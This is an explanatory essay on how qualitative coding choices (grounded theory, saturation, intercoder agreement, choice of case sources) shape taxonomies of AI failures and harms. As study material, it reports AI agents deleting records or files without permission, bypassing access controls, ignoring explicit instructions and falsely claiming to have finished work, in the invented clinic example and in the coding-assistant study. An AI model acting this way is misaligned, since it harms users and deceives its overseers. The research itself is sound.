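# How inductive coding choices shape taxonomies of AI failures and harms

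## How reading and labelling cases produces a taxonomy

A taxonomy of AI failures or harms is a list of categories with definitions, often sorted into larger groups. Researchers, companies and public bodies use these lists to count incidents, compare systems and decide which tests to write. To build many of them, a team collects and reads records of AI systems going wrong, attaches short labels (*codes*) to what it sees, and merges the labels until a manageable number of categories remains. Cemri and colleagues (2025) used roughly this method to build MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in systems made of several AI agents. The method comes from sociology, nursing research and psychology, where people have argued for decades about what a list made this way is worth.

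Two careful teams could read the same records and produce different lists of categories. How often this happens, and how much the lists differ, matters for work that builds on the taxonomy. For example, a benchmark based on a taxonomy has test items for the listed categories, but probably none for a problem that the team merged into another category or dropped.

### Failure, hazard, harm and risk

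Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to merge duplicate entries in its patient list. The agent matches patients by name alone and deletes the older entry in each pair, so some patients who share a name with someone else lose their records. The deletion is a *failure* because the system did not do what the clinic wanted. The gaps in the records are a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. If a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose allergy note was deleted, and the patient falls ill, the illness is the *harm*. *Risk* is the likelihood of such an illness combined with its severity.

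Failure and harm can occur without each other. If a system fails but a technician restores last night's backup in time, nobody is hurt. A clinic that tells its agent to delete the records of everyone with an unpaid bill can hurt patients even though the agent does what its operator wants. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) mainly distinguishes actual harm (incidents, serious incidents and disasters) from potential harm (hazards and serious hazards). According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a summary by a British trade association, the draft definition of an incident includes harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, so it would cover patients hurt by the unpaid-bills policy even though nothing malfunctioned.

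Published taxonomies often mix these things. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) points to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and to a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell that lists security breaches alongside monetary loss. Pownall founded AIAAIC, a project that documents AI incidents, and one of the paper's complaints is that the International AI Safety Report mislabelled AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as one of hazards. Pownall and Kanayama are therefore not neutral, but their examples hold up because a missing fail-safe hurts nobody by itself. The mixture can also make coders appear to disagree about a case when they have only labelled different points in it, such as the clinic's deletion and the allergic reaction.

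### Starting with a list or without one

In *deductive* coding the analyst applies a list of codes fixed in advance, while in *inductive* coding the analyst derives the codes from the raw data. *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024) also calls inductive coding "open coding". A deductive coder might come to the clinic's case with a list containing "tool error", "misread instruction" and "missing verification" and decide which fits. This is quick, and the counts can be compared with those from earlier studies that used the same list, but a kind of failure nobody anticipated ends up under "other". An inductive coder can name the new kind of failure, but the resulting list depends more on who read the cases and which cases they had.

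Mixed designs start with some codes and let the reading change them or add to them. The difference between designs is one of degree. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, hold that pure induction does not exist, because nobody reads data without assumptions about what the data represent and what counts as knowledge. Both are psychologists writing about interviews and similar material, but the point applies to AI cases too. In the clinic's case, a software tester will probably see "missing verification" first, while a nurse may start with the allergy note.

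*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of tools for people who build large AI models, found that taxonomies of harms and hazards are frequently based on existing benchmarks. It recommends using empirical observation and studies with real users instead. A taxonomy drawn from today's benchmarks will tend to lead developers to build more benchmarks of the same kind.

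### From raw text to category

The best-known inductive procedure is *grounded theory*, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) describes its steps. A grounded theory should go beyond a list to explain why something happens and under what conditions.

In *open coding*, the first step, the analyst breaks the data into incidents, compares them and gives similar ones the same conceptual label. In Corbin and Strauss's example, a respondent describes spreading activities over the morning and resting between shaving and bathing, and the researcher labels this "pacing". The researcher later groups "pacing" with "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" under the more abstract heading "Self Strategies for Controlling Illness".

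Researchers can apply the same method to a trace, which is the full record of what one or more AI agents said and did during a task. Suppose the clinic's agent works with a second agent that checks its edits. The text, codes and categories below are invented.

| Raw text in the trace | Open code | Category after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "The names match, so this is the same patient." | treating a weak match as proof | Acting on an untested assumption |
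| "Deleting the older entry in 412 pairs." | deleting when asked to merge | Replacing the task with an easier one |
| "Entry count fell by 412, as expected. Approved." | checking the total, not the patients | Checking the wrong thing |
| "All duplicates are now merged." | reporting success without looking | Acting on an untested assumption |

The move to the last column depends on *constant comparison*. The analyst compares each new incident with the earlier ones to see whether it is the same kind of thing. If a checker in a travel agent's trace approves an itinerary because it has the right number of flights, without looking at the dates, the analyst adds a second instance to "checking the total" and perhaps gives the code a wider name. Comparison can also lead the analyst to split a code. "Reporting success without looking" might turn out to cover both agents that could not look and agents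 that could but did not.

Every concept is provisional at this stage. Corbin and Strauss require a concept to appear repeatedly or be "significantly absent", and they tell the investigator to discard even a favourite concept if the data do not support its relevance. Absence is of interest when studying failures. In the clinic's trace, for example, nobody makes a backup before deleting 412 entries, but an analyst will notice this only if they expect a backup.

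In *axial coding* the analyst relates a category to its subcategories: the conditions that give rise to it, the context, the actions involved and the consequences. For "checking the wrong thing", the condition might be that the checking agent sees only totals, and the consequence might be that a bad deletion goes through. The analyst can then test this hypothesis on more traces. For Corbin and Strauss, a single incident neither confirms nor refutes it. If a checker sees only totals but still refuses approval, that case may be a variation with its own conditions.

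*Selective coding* ties the categories to one core category. Corbin and Strauss admit that this can be hard, because several schemes may fit the same material and even experienced researchers sometimes have to weigh one against another. The clinic's codes would support at least two core categories. "Agents accept stand-ins for evidence" attributes the problem to how the agents behave, while "agents receive too little information to do the job" attributes it to how somebody set up the system. The same four lines of text could fit either category, and a developer would fix different things depending on which taxonomy they read.

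Throughout this process, the analyst writes *memos*, running notes on what the categories mean and why they changed. Corbin and Strauss recommend writing them from the first coding session to the end of the project, because a researcher who skips them loses conceptual detail. In a failure taxonomy, a reader could learn from the memos why the analyst put "deleting when asked to merge" in a particular category.

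Grounded theory also prescribes how to collect data. Analysis begins with the first interview or observation and guides the choice of the next one. Corbin and Strauss write that gathering most of the data before analysis begins violates the foundations of the method. A team that codes a fixed archive of traces is therefore using grounded theory's coding steps without its sampling procedure.

Collection stops at *saturation*. Braun and Clarke's *To saturate or not to saturate?* distinguishes two meanings of the word. Theoretical saturation, the older and stricter idea, is the point at which the analyst can fully explain the properties of the categories and the relations between them. Data saturation means only that new material yields no new codes. Guest and colleagues (2006), whose study Braun and Clarke review, found 94% of their high-frequency codes within the first six interviews and 97%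 within twelve. Hennink and colleagues (2017) judged their list of codes stable after nine of 25 interviews, but they needed 16 to 24 interviews to fully understand rare and abstract codes, and never fully understood some of them. A list that has stopped growing therefore probably includes the common codes. It is much weaker evidence that the rare ones have been found, which matters in AI safety because a rare failure may be the most important one.

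### Whether two analysts should agree

Corbin and Strauss thought that a second investigator "should be able to arrive at the same general scheme" if they had the same theoretical perspective as the first, followed the same general rules for collecting and analysing data, and worked under similar conditions. These requirements are demanding, and even the founders of grounded theory, Glaser and Strauss, did not keep a shared perspective. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* recounts that Glaser answered Strauss and Corbin's 1990 textbook with a book subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing* and regarded their version as a remodelled method.

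The wider dispute concerns *thematic analysis*, a family of methods for finding patterns across a set of texts. In *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke sort the family into three schools, which they call coding reliability, codebook and reflexive. They acknowledge that some of the people they place in a school would not accept the description.

Coding-reliability researchers write a codebook, have several people apply it independently and measure how often their codes match, usually with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance. The reasoning behind this is clearest in content analysis, a neighbouring field. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), Hayes and Krippendorff treat agreement between independent coders as evidence that data reflect properties of the thing under study, on which other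 people could agree, rather than the coders' idiosyncrasies. For agreement to count as evidence, they say, the coders must follow common instructions and work separately, the cases should approximate a random sample, and the coders should be of a kind that others could find elsewhere. Krippendorff adds, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, that unreliable data make it hard for other scholars and critics to interpret published findings or build on them. O'Connor and Joffe make a more modest case in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), granting that the practice is controversial but crediting it with making an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate.

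In *reflexive* thematic analysis, their own approach, Braun and Clarke reject agreement between coders as a test of quality, mainly because they think analysts make themes rather than find them in the data. Analysts also draw on theory, training and experience, so the same dataset can support more than one analysis. If that is right, a second coder who arrives at a different theme has not made an error, and forcing the two to agree discards an interpretation. Braun and Clarke still call some analyses thin and unconvincing and others rich and insightful, but they expect the difference to come from long engagement with the material, and it is normal to have a single analyst.

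Another of their objections is more awkward for people who build taxonomies: themes that a team fixes early, so that several coders can apply them, tend to summarise a topic. Braun and Clarke criticise a study of patients with multiple sclerosis whose two themes were "facilitators" and "barriers" to talking about stress, because the material under each heading shares a subject but has no idea in common. "Communication problems between agents" would be a similar heading. "Agents take another agent's approval as proof" is a claim about what goes wrong, but coders may find it harder to apply consistently.

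*Codebook* approaches fall in between. Researchers work from a structured list, often because a team must divide the material and meet a deadline, but they can revise the list as they read and do not usually judge quality by agreement between coders. Braun and Clarke consider this a reasonable compromise for applied research with fixed information needs, which describes much work on AI failures. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) report that computing researchers frequently debate how, and even whether, to establish reliability.

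Part of the disagreement goes away once we separate applying a list of codes from writing one. Hayes and Krippendorff's test starts from common instructions, so a high score shows that people can apply one list in the same way. Two teams with quite different lists could both score well, and the scores would not show whether either team would have written the other's list. Braun and Clarke's objection applies most strongly to writing the list. It is a much weaker defence for a team that publishes percentages. Suppose a paper reports that one system checks the wrong thing in 20% of its traces and another in 10% (invented figures). The comparison is worth little unless another coder with the same codebook would get about the same numbers. Braun and Clarke don't need that assurance, because they are critical of reporting how frequent a theme is.

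Chen and colleagues try to compare coders' lists of codes directly. They pool the codes, merge those that mean nearly the same thing, and measure how much of the pool each coder covered and how many codes only that coder produced. They treat a code that only one coder produced as a possible contribution. They tested the procedure on 127 messages from an online community around a physics learning tool, with four human coders and four differently instructed runs of a language model. Measured overlap between coders rose when the algorithm merged codes by definition as well as by label, so the apparent similarity of two lists depends partly on how readily different labels are treated as the same code. The pool contains only what the coders noticed, so a failure that all of them missed would not lower anyone's score.

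### The chain of choices

A team with a folder of traces like the clinic's makes its decisions in a rough order, and each decision limits the next. It chooses which cases to read and when to stop; traces from clinic software will not show how agents fail at booking travel. It chooses the readers, who may be engineers, nurses or the people whose records disappeared. Somebody then merges the readers' labels. Coders who have to reach a target for agreement may rewrite or drop labels they cannot apply the same way. If the team keeps only failures that most coders noticed or that appeared in enough cases, it may drop "deleting when asked to merge" because that happened once. A language model may do any or all of these jobs. Finally, someone turns the categories into test items, counts and rankings, often without having seen the labels that were dropped.

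## Which cases are read, and when reading stops

Suppose four teams each build a taxonomy of agent failures from a different source of cases. Only some of them would see the case of the clinic's deleted patient records. A team that reads benchmark traces would have the full record of what the agents did. But if the benchmark only tests whether the number of entries fell by 412, the run counts as a success and the team may never open it. A team that reads bug reports would see the case only if somebody at the clinic blamed the software and complained publicly to its developers. A team that reads news stories would probably see it only if a journalist or lawyer heard about the illness of the patient with the penicillin allergy. A team that reads research papers would see it only if a researcher had found the problem worth studying.

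### The same taxonomy applied to papers and bug reports

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, measured how much the source of failure records matters. They studied systems in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and revises its work. They used one taxonomy of 65 failure types to label 397 records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss its faults. The differences below therefore do not come from using different taxonomies.

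| Failure type | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failure | 11 (2.8%) | 315 (26.3%) |
| Tool misuse | 11 (2.8%) | 178 (14.9%) |
| Input formatting failure | 0 | 65 (5.4%) |
| Planning failure | 32 (8.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| Perception interpretation failure | 34 (8.6%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Generalization failure | 17 (4.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |

An API is the interface through which one program calls another. In an external API or tool failure, the agent sends a valid request, but the outside service is down or has changed. Someone who read only GitHub would rank this failure first and might not create a category for planning, while someone who read only the papers would have no category for badly formatted input.

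Li and colleagues warn repeatedly that the contrast shows what each source makes visible, not how often these failures happen in deployed systems. Several explanations would fit the numbers. An outage produces an error message that a user can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may produce a mediocre result that nobody reports. Researchers may find planning more interesting to write about than a changed API. The search may also have contributed, because on GitHub the team looked for words such as "timeout", "crash", "wrong tool" and "invalid output", which fit tool problems better than bad plans.

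They did rule out some simpler explanations for the difference between GitHub and the papers. Many GitHub records come from the same discussions (301 of the 467 discussions and code changes they used contained more than one failure), so a few noisy projects could have produced it. They checked this using the share of failures that arise while the agent is carrying out its plan, which was 77.3% on GitHub and 30.7% in the papers. That gap of 46.6 percentage points stayed between 43 and 47 when they dropped the ten largest projects, capped each project's contribution or weighted the projects differently. It was 47.2 points when they kept only the 22 papers that were empirical studies of language-model agents. The difference is therefore stable in these two collections, but they note that the checks cannot show whether a missing failure never happened or just wasn't reported.

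Pooling the sources doesn't solve the problem. External API and tool failures make up 20.5% of the combined records, largely because GitHub supplied three quarters of the records. Weighting the two sources equally would lower the figure to about 14.6%, but neither figure is a failure rate for any real population of agents.

A lopsided collection of cases can still show that a category exists. The 65 input formatting failures happened, whatever their true share of all failures. But a lopsided collection is much weaker evidence that a missing category is rare, or that one category is more common than another. Li and colleagues also tested their finished taxonomy on 69 failures from 12 later papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers failures in later papers, but the test included no new bug reports, news stories or private company records.

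### What the filter removes

Two teams can also use the same website and get different lists. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied safety failures of coding assistants during ordinary work, using 185 papers and 547 GitHub issues (user reports about a piece of software). They started with 19 systems and dropped six because those systems' issue pages mostly concerned interface bugs, local set-up errors and API problems. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to study how the models behave, but it removes much of the kind of material that dominates the GitHub half of the other study.

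Without those systems, the most common category was breaking a user's explicit instructions, with 221 issues. Destructive operations, such as deleting files without permission, had 134, and bypassing access controls had 100. Another 86 issues were labeled deception, meaning that an agent claimed to have done something with no evidence that it had. Breaking explicit instructions appeared in only two of the 185 papers, and the other three categories appeared in none. Package hallucination, in which a model writes code that relies on a nonexistent software package, appeared in six papers but only one issue.

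Al Hasan and Biswas interpret this as a gap between what researchers study and what users experience. That is plausible, but users also choose which problems to report. A user who tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can often fix it in minutes. One user in the study lost 3,421 lines of working code and had much more reason to complain. The researchers' filter also matters. Three language models cut 16,586 issues to 789 before human review, so any failure the models did not recognise as a safety problem was unlikely to reach a human coder.

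Benchmark traces don't depend on who chooses to complain, but they are filtered by the test that decides whether a run succeeded. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for "silent failures", code that passes the available tests but contains a security weakness. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 valid traces. They set aside code that failed to parse or failed its tests, ran security checks on the rest, and reviewed the 252 flagged cases, confirming 170 as silent failures.

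All 170 would count as successes on a benchmark that only checks whether the tests pass, so a team that opened only the failed runs would have found none of them. Conversely, the taxonomy of Bai and colleagues leaves out crashes and failed tests by design. It also leaves out weaknesses that their scanner and scoring rule did not flag, and they say that performance and privacy problems are outside its scope.

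### News stories and incident databases

Taxonomies of harm often start from incident databases such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors turn public reports into numbered incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) describe their difficulties in editing it. When they wrote, they had more than 750 incidents, drawn mainly from media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, and they thanked 96 named submitters. A harm enters such a database only if someone notices it and connects it with an AI system, someone publishes an account, and someone submits or finds that account.

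According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a commercial service to group news articles into events and language models to identify which events are incidents or hazards. It adds articles to an event for four days, to catch the peak of media coverage. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

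Selective news coverage affects the categories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, notes that the media tend to publish what is surprising or controversial, and that the reports in the AIID are almost exclusively in English. The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, because often one prolific submitter has added many of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' financial disclosures, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

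Slow harms are especially hard to find this way. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both the AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over years is unlikely to appear. The AIID does accept some such cases, including YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showing more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election, but Paeth and colleagues say these are perhaps the hardest incidents to analyse and compare. They see a similar problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, and an editor could record it as one incident or as one for each family.

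*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases. Its authors expect dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems to be under-counted, because these rarely produce a reportable event. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, rather than from a child. A taxonomy built from these cases would probably reflect adults' concerns better than the children's own.

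The same search can also produce quite different counts in different databases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AIID and 77 in the OECD's monitor. Removing duplicates and stories about the general problem reduced the 77 to three individual cases. One co-author, Sean McGregor, works for the organisation behind the AIID.

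Mengesha and colleagues then used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate the true number of such conversations at roughly 4 million in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. Conversations in which users sought support for such problems rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period. The estimated share that went wrong therefore fell, while the matching entries rose from two to 12 in one database and from eight to 77 in the other. They have only medium confidence in these estimates, which assume that users of other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's, but even a large error would not close the gap between 12 entries and millions of conversations.

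Attention to AI failures also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that public interest in AI raises the number of reported incidents, but that journalists may cover individual cases less as the technology becomes routine. A taxonomy drawn from one year's news could therefore give far more space to harms that were new that year than to harms that had become ordinary.

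Incident databases record harm to people outside the laboratory, which benchmark traces cannot do, but they often omit the failure that led to the harm. Paeth and colleagues frequently have no access to the system's design or logs, and one taxonomy used with the AI Incident Database has annotators mark whether a technical cause is known or only possible. Bug reports tend to describe the error in detail but say little about anyone it hurt. The choice of source therefore partly determines whether a team produces a taxonomy of failures or one of harms.

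### When to stop

After choosing a source, a team has to decide how much of it to read. In grounded theory, coding stops at saturation, but each team needs a rule for deciding when it has reached that point. Bai and colleagues considered coding complete when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. Li and colleagues froze their taxonomy when another pass through the records revealed no recurring mechanism without a category, so a mechanism that appeared only once did not require them to continue.

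The first rule can miss rare failures. If a share *p* of traces contain a certain failure and a team draws *n* traces at random and independently, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure in 1% of traces, the chance that it is absent from 100 traces is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the first batch of 50 produces codes and the next two produce nothing new, the team stops after 150 traces, and the chance that the failure is absent from all of them is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%.

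| Share of traces with the failure | Chance of missing it in 100 traces | In 150 traces | In 1,030 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.05% | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 22% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 47% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 86% | 36% |

The team is more likely to miss at least one rare failure when there are several. Suppose a system has ten, each in 1% of traces and independent of the others (invented figures). After 150 random traces, the team should expect to have missed about two of them, and the chance that it has missed at least one is 92%. To have a 95% chance of seeing any particular 1% failure at least once, it would need 299 traces. For a failure in one trace in a thousand, it would need about 3,000. Even a failure that rare would occur about a thousand times a day in an agent that handles a million tasks a day.

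These figures also hold only if the coder recognises the failure the first time it appears. A coder who overlooks it half the time would need about twice as many traces.

The 1,030 traces in Bai and colleagues' study were not independent, because seven frameworks attempted the same 150 tasks and all seven used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks produced code with the same type of weakness, and these repeated failures account for 107 of the 170 confirmed cases. If the task alone determined the failure, seven attempts at a task would be no more informative than one, and the 1,030 traces would be equivalent to about 150 random draws. The chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of tasks would then be 22%, whereas 1,030 independent traces should be ample for finding one. The effective sample size is probably between 150 and 1,030, since the frameworks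 did not fail identically.

The number of failures in each batch also matters. Only 170 of the 1,030 traces held a confirmed silent failure, so 100 typical traces would contain about 16 or 17. If the stopping rule counts traces of every kind, the coder may have seen fewer than 20 failures in the two batches that produced nothing new.

Two of the ten final codes rest on a single case each. One of them, "Vulnerable Test Code", covers an agent that reintroduced a previously fixed weakness into a project through the test code it wrote. This case scored 29.0 on the study's measure of how easily an attacker could exploit the software, higher than the average for any other code, though one case and a rough scoring formula are too little evidence to call it the most dangerous failure in the study. The sample could easily have missed this case, and readers would then have had no sign that this kind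 of failure existed.

### Choosing cases on purpose

The calculation above applies to random reading, but Bai and colleagues used *purposive sampling*, which means picking cases they expected to learn from. They chose the first 50 tasks to cover a broad range of security weaknesses, the next 50 to follow up patterns that had recurred or were unclear, and the last 50 to add examples to codes that had few. This is closer to grounded theory's procedure than coding a fixed archive is.

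Purposive sampling can find every code with far fewer sources than random sampling. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 sources each and counted how many sources a researcher would need to see every code at least once. With 101 mostly rare codes, random selection generally took more than 1,000 sources. A researcher who could make sure each new source added at least one new code needed about 46, and one with almost complete knowledge of which source held which codes needed about 20.

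The smaller numbers depend on knowing which sources will add something new. The simulation discards any source that would add nothing new and leaves it out of the total. An interviewer can approximate this by asking people a few questions before choosing whom to interview. A coder usually has to read a trace to find out what is in it, so even discarded traces take time. Van Rijnsoever considers random selection a suitable model when researchers learn nothing along the way about where new codes might be, and gives the analysis of documents or websites as an example. He also treats random selection as a worst case against which a team can check its sample.

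Targeted reading works best for failures the team already suspects. Looking for more examples of a thinly supported code can turn one case into five, but it may not reveal a failure nobody has imagined. A sensible compromise would be to target most of the reading and keep some traces for a random draw at the end. If 100 randomly drawn traces contain nothing new, the team can say with 95% confidence that any particular failure it has missed occurs in fewer than about 3% of traces.

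Purposive sampling has two other drawbacks. It produces fewer repeats. In the simulation, each code appeared only one to three times on average under the most efficient strategy, which leaves little protection against a mistaken code. Purposive sampling also makes percentages hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues report that 48.2% of their confirmed failures were omissions, in which the agent left out a necessary security measure. But they chose later tasks partly based on what earlier ones had shown, and they say they aimed to cover patterns rather than to be statistically representative. The percentage therefore describes their corpus and could differ for another set of tasks.

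### Meaning or counts

Many qualitative researchers would object to the whole calculation. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methodology guide, qualitative research does not try to estimate the characteristics of a population, so statistical sample-size formulas do not apply to it. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes the aim as seeing an issue "and its meanings from as many angles as possible". On this view, researchers should decide when to stop reading by judging theoretical saturation, not by counting the traces since the last new code.

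A case in Bai and colleagues shows why this position is reasonable. An agent in the planning role forgot to restrict which files a user could open. The agent in the engineering role followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking that it worked. Reading 500 more traces might not add to what an analyst learns from understanding how the omission passed through all three roles. The objection also exposes a weakness in rules that stop the reading when new codes no longer appear, because the number of new codes depends on how finely the analyst divides the material. Bai and colleagues have six codes for omissions but put all 36 incomplete defences under one code, "Weak Mitigation". An analyst who divided those 36 more finely would have kept finding new codes for longer.

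The reply works less well for a taxonomy that other people will use as a checklist. A safety team that takes its test items from the list needs to know what could be missing, and a deep understanding of the listed failures does not provide that. Methodologists also disagree about whether saturation is a good standard. The same methodology guide reports criticism that the idea is vague and inconsistently applied, and describes an alternative called *information power*, in which the number of cases needed depends on the study's aim, sample, theory, data quality and type of analysis. By this standard, a broad study of a varied population needs more cases than a narrow study of a specific group, so a taxonomy meant to cover everything that can go wrong with AI agents would need a great many.

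## Who does the coding

People who publish a taxonomy often code the cases themselves. They know the definitions well and can rewrite a code as soon as it stops fitting. But they also know what they hope to find, and two people who wrote a codebook together may agree for reasons an outsider would not share. That makes it hard to meet Hayes and Krippendorff's condition that other researchers could find similar coders.

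A team can instead hire experts, such as nurses to read the clinic's trace. Nurses would know that a missing allergy note is dangerous, but they might not notice that the checking agent was given only totals. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, cost less and can come from many backgrounds. They usually get a finished list of labels and short instructions, so they have little chance to propose a new category. Participants from civil society, such as volunteers or staff of advocacy groups, know which complaints recur, but they may also have a cause to advance. The people affected by a failure know about consequences that never appear in a log.

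Suppose one of the clinic's patients spends three afternoons persuading doctors that her earlier diagnoses were real. She notices this harm because it happened to her, and she might call it "having to prove my own history". An engineer reading the trace sees 412 deletions and would probably call the problem "data loss". If the team hears her account, it still has to decide whether her label should become a category. A team that writes tests for agents might leave it out, because the tests are about what the agent does and her label describes what happened to her afterwards.

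### Choosing a label and choosing the list

When coders write a list of labels instead of applying an existing one, they can disagree about which labels should exist, not just which label fits a case. Most studies of rater diversity measure only disagreement about fit. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and DIVE, a similar dataset for generated images, collect judgements of the same outputs from people of different backgrounds. These ratings can show that one group finds outputs harmful more often than another. But the raters all answer questions that the researchers wrote, so a harm left out of the questions will not appear in the ratings, however varied the raters are.

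High agreement between coders can hide a missing category. Suppose two coders label a set of incidents that includes 20 in which students made fake nude images of classmates (the figures are invented). The list of categories has "privacy loss" but nothing about sexual depiction, so both coders file all 20 under "privacy loss". The team then adds "sexualization". One coder moves all 20 cases to the new label, while the other moves 15 and leaves five in which the images are less explicit. Agreement on these cases drops from 100% to 75%, but readers can now see from the results that some incidents involved sexual depiction.

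To study disagreement about the list itself, researchers have to give several people the same material and let each of them write the labels.

### Several analysts, one set of data

*The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (Armstrong and colleagues, 1997) reports an early experiment in which six researchers each identified themes in the same focus group transcript. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently. Such differences matter a lot in a taxonomy, because its headings determine what people later count together. The experiment used only six people and one transcript, so it cannot show how much analysts usually differ.

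In *Different Researchers, Different Results*, Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison, with 65 students and seven researchers. Some of the students coded interviews about why people trust or follow computer security advice. Each of these students first coded two interviews alone, then merged codes with a partner, coded four more interviews and drew a map of the main concepts. Three pairs of researchers did the same, one pair with all 18 interviews. Other students and one pair of researchers wrote lists of codes for short survey answers in which people named a piece of security advice.

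All the researchers' maps touched on three broad concepts: whether advice is effective, whether it is realistic, and whether people trust it. Most of the student maps also covered effectiveness and realism, but many left out trust. The agreement on these concepts means little, because all three were in the research questions that the coders had received. One pair of researchers added a fourth broad concept, the process by which people adopt advice. The lower-level concepts varied widely. The 16 maps contained 27 of them, and many appeared in only a few maps.

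Even the survey answers, which were meant to be easy, produced quite different lists. Ortloff and colleagues found 71 distinct pieces of advice across the groups' codebooks. The average codebook contained about 29 of them, or 40%, and only 15 appeared in at least ten of the 16 codebooks that were detailed enough to compare. The groups agreed more on concrete subjects than on vague ones. Five of the nine codes about security software appeared in at least ten codebooks, compared with three of the 28 about being careful online. On that subject, one group might write "be suspicious of links" and another "don't click links from unknown people". Some of the variation comes from the study's design. The groups had different samples of answers, nobody told them how detailed their codes should be, and some students probably put in more effort than others.

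Partners also applied their shared codebook less consistently to the interviews than to the survey answers. Median agreement within a group was 0.41 for the interviews and 0.70 for the survey, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers agreed with their partners about as much as students did, but the content of their maps differed. If Ortloff and colleagues had measured only agreement within pairs, they would have missed this difference in what students and researchers thought worth recording.

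The interview study also shows how much a list can depend on one person. On average, 28% of the concepts in a group's final map had been in more than one member's first codebook, and another 35% emerged only after the partners started working together. Most of the others came from a single coder, so replacing that coder would probably have changed the map. In three student groups, one partner contributed no concept of their own to the final map.

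Ortloff and colleagues conclude that complex material benefits from several coders who talk to each other. Halpin (2025) is more sceptical, arguing in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* that power imbalances and pressure to align can discourage dissent and reinforce the prevailing view. The three student groups would fit that argument, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that one partner had a better first codebook. A concept that appears only after discussion may be something that neither coder saw alone, or it may be a vague heading that both can accept.

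Training seems to have affected the coding. Most student maps included specific pieces of security advice, while none of the researchers' maps did. The students' analysis was also closer to that of researchers from their own institution than to that of the pair from another institution. Both members of that pair regarded themselves as social constructionists, who hold that people build knowledge through shared meanings, while the two researchers recruited from the students' institution had a positivist outlook, closer to that of the natural sciences. The study had only three pairs of researchers, so it cannot separate the effects of institution and philosophy from each other or from chance. Two of the people who compared the maps had also taught the students and drawn one of the maps. Still, the study gives some reason to think that five colleagues from one laboratory offer fewer than five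 independent readings.

### A review of harms to disabled people

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications and labelled 175 instances of harm. They started with Shelby and colleagues' 2023 general taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems. Most cases fitted it, but Wang and colleagues identified three patterns that existing taxonomies lacked. The labels in the last column below are illustrative.

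| Added pattern | Example | Likely label without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to verify output | An app tells a blind person that a stranger is a friend, and the person cannot check | Recognition error |
| Rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology | An organisation replaces sign-language interpreters with a cheap and worse automatic service | Poor translation |
| Legitimization of the medical model of disability | A developer presents disability as a defect for AI to detect or remove | None, if the system is accurate |

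A sighted coder might well treat the app's mistake as an ordinary error, since a sighted user would notice and correct it. For the blind user, being unable to check the answer is a separate problem from the error itself. Making the system more accurate reduces errors, but the user still has to rely on answers they cannot check. A common remedy is to show which part of an image led to the system's answer, but this does not help someone who cannot see the image.

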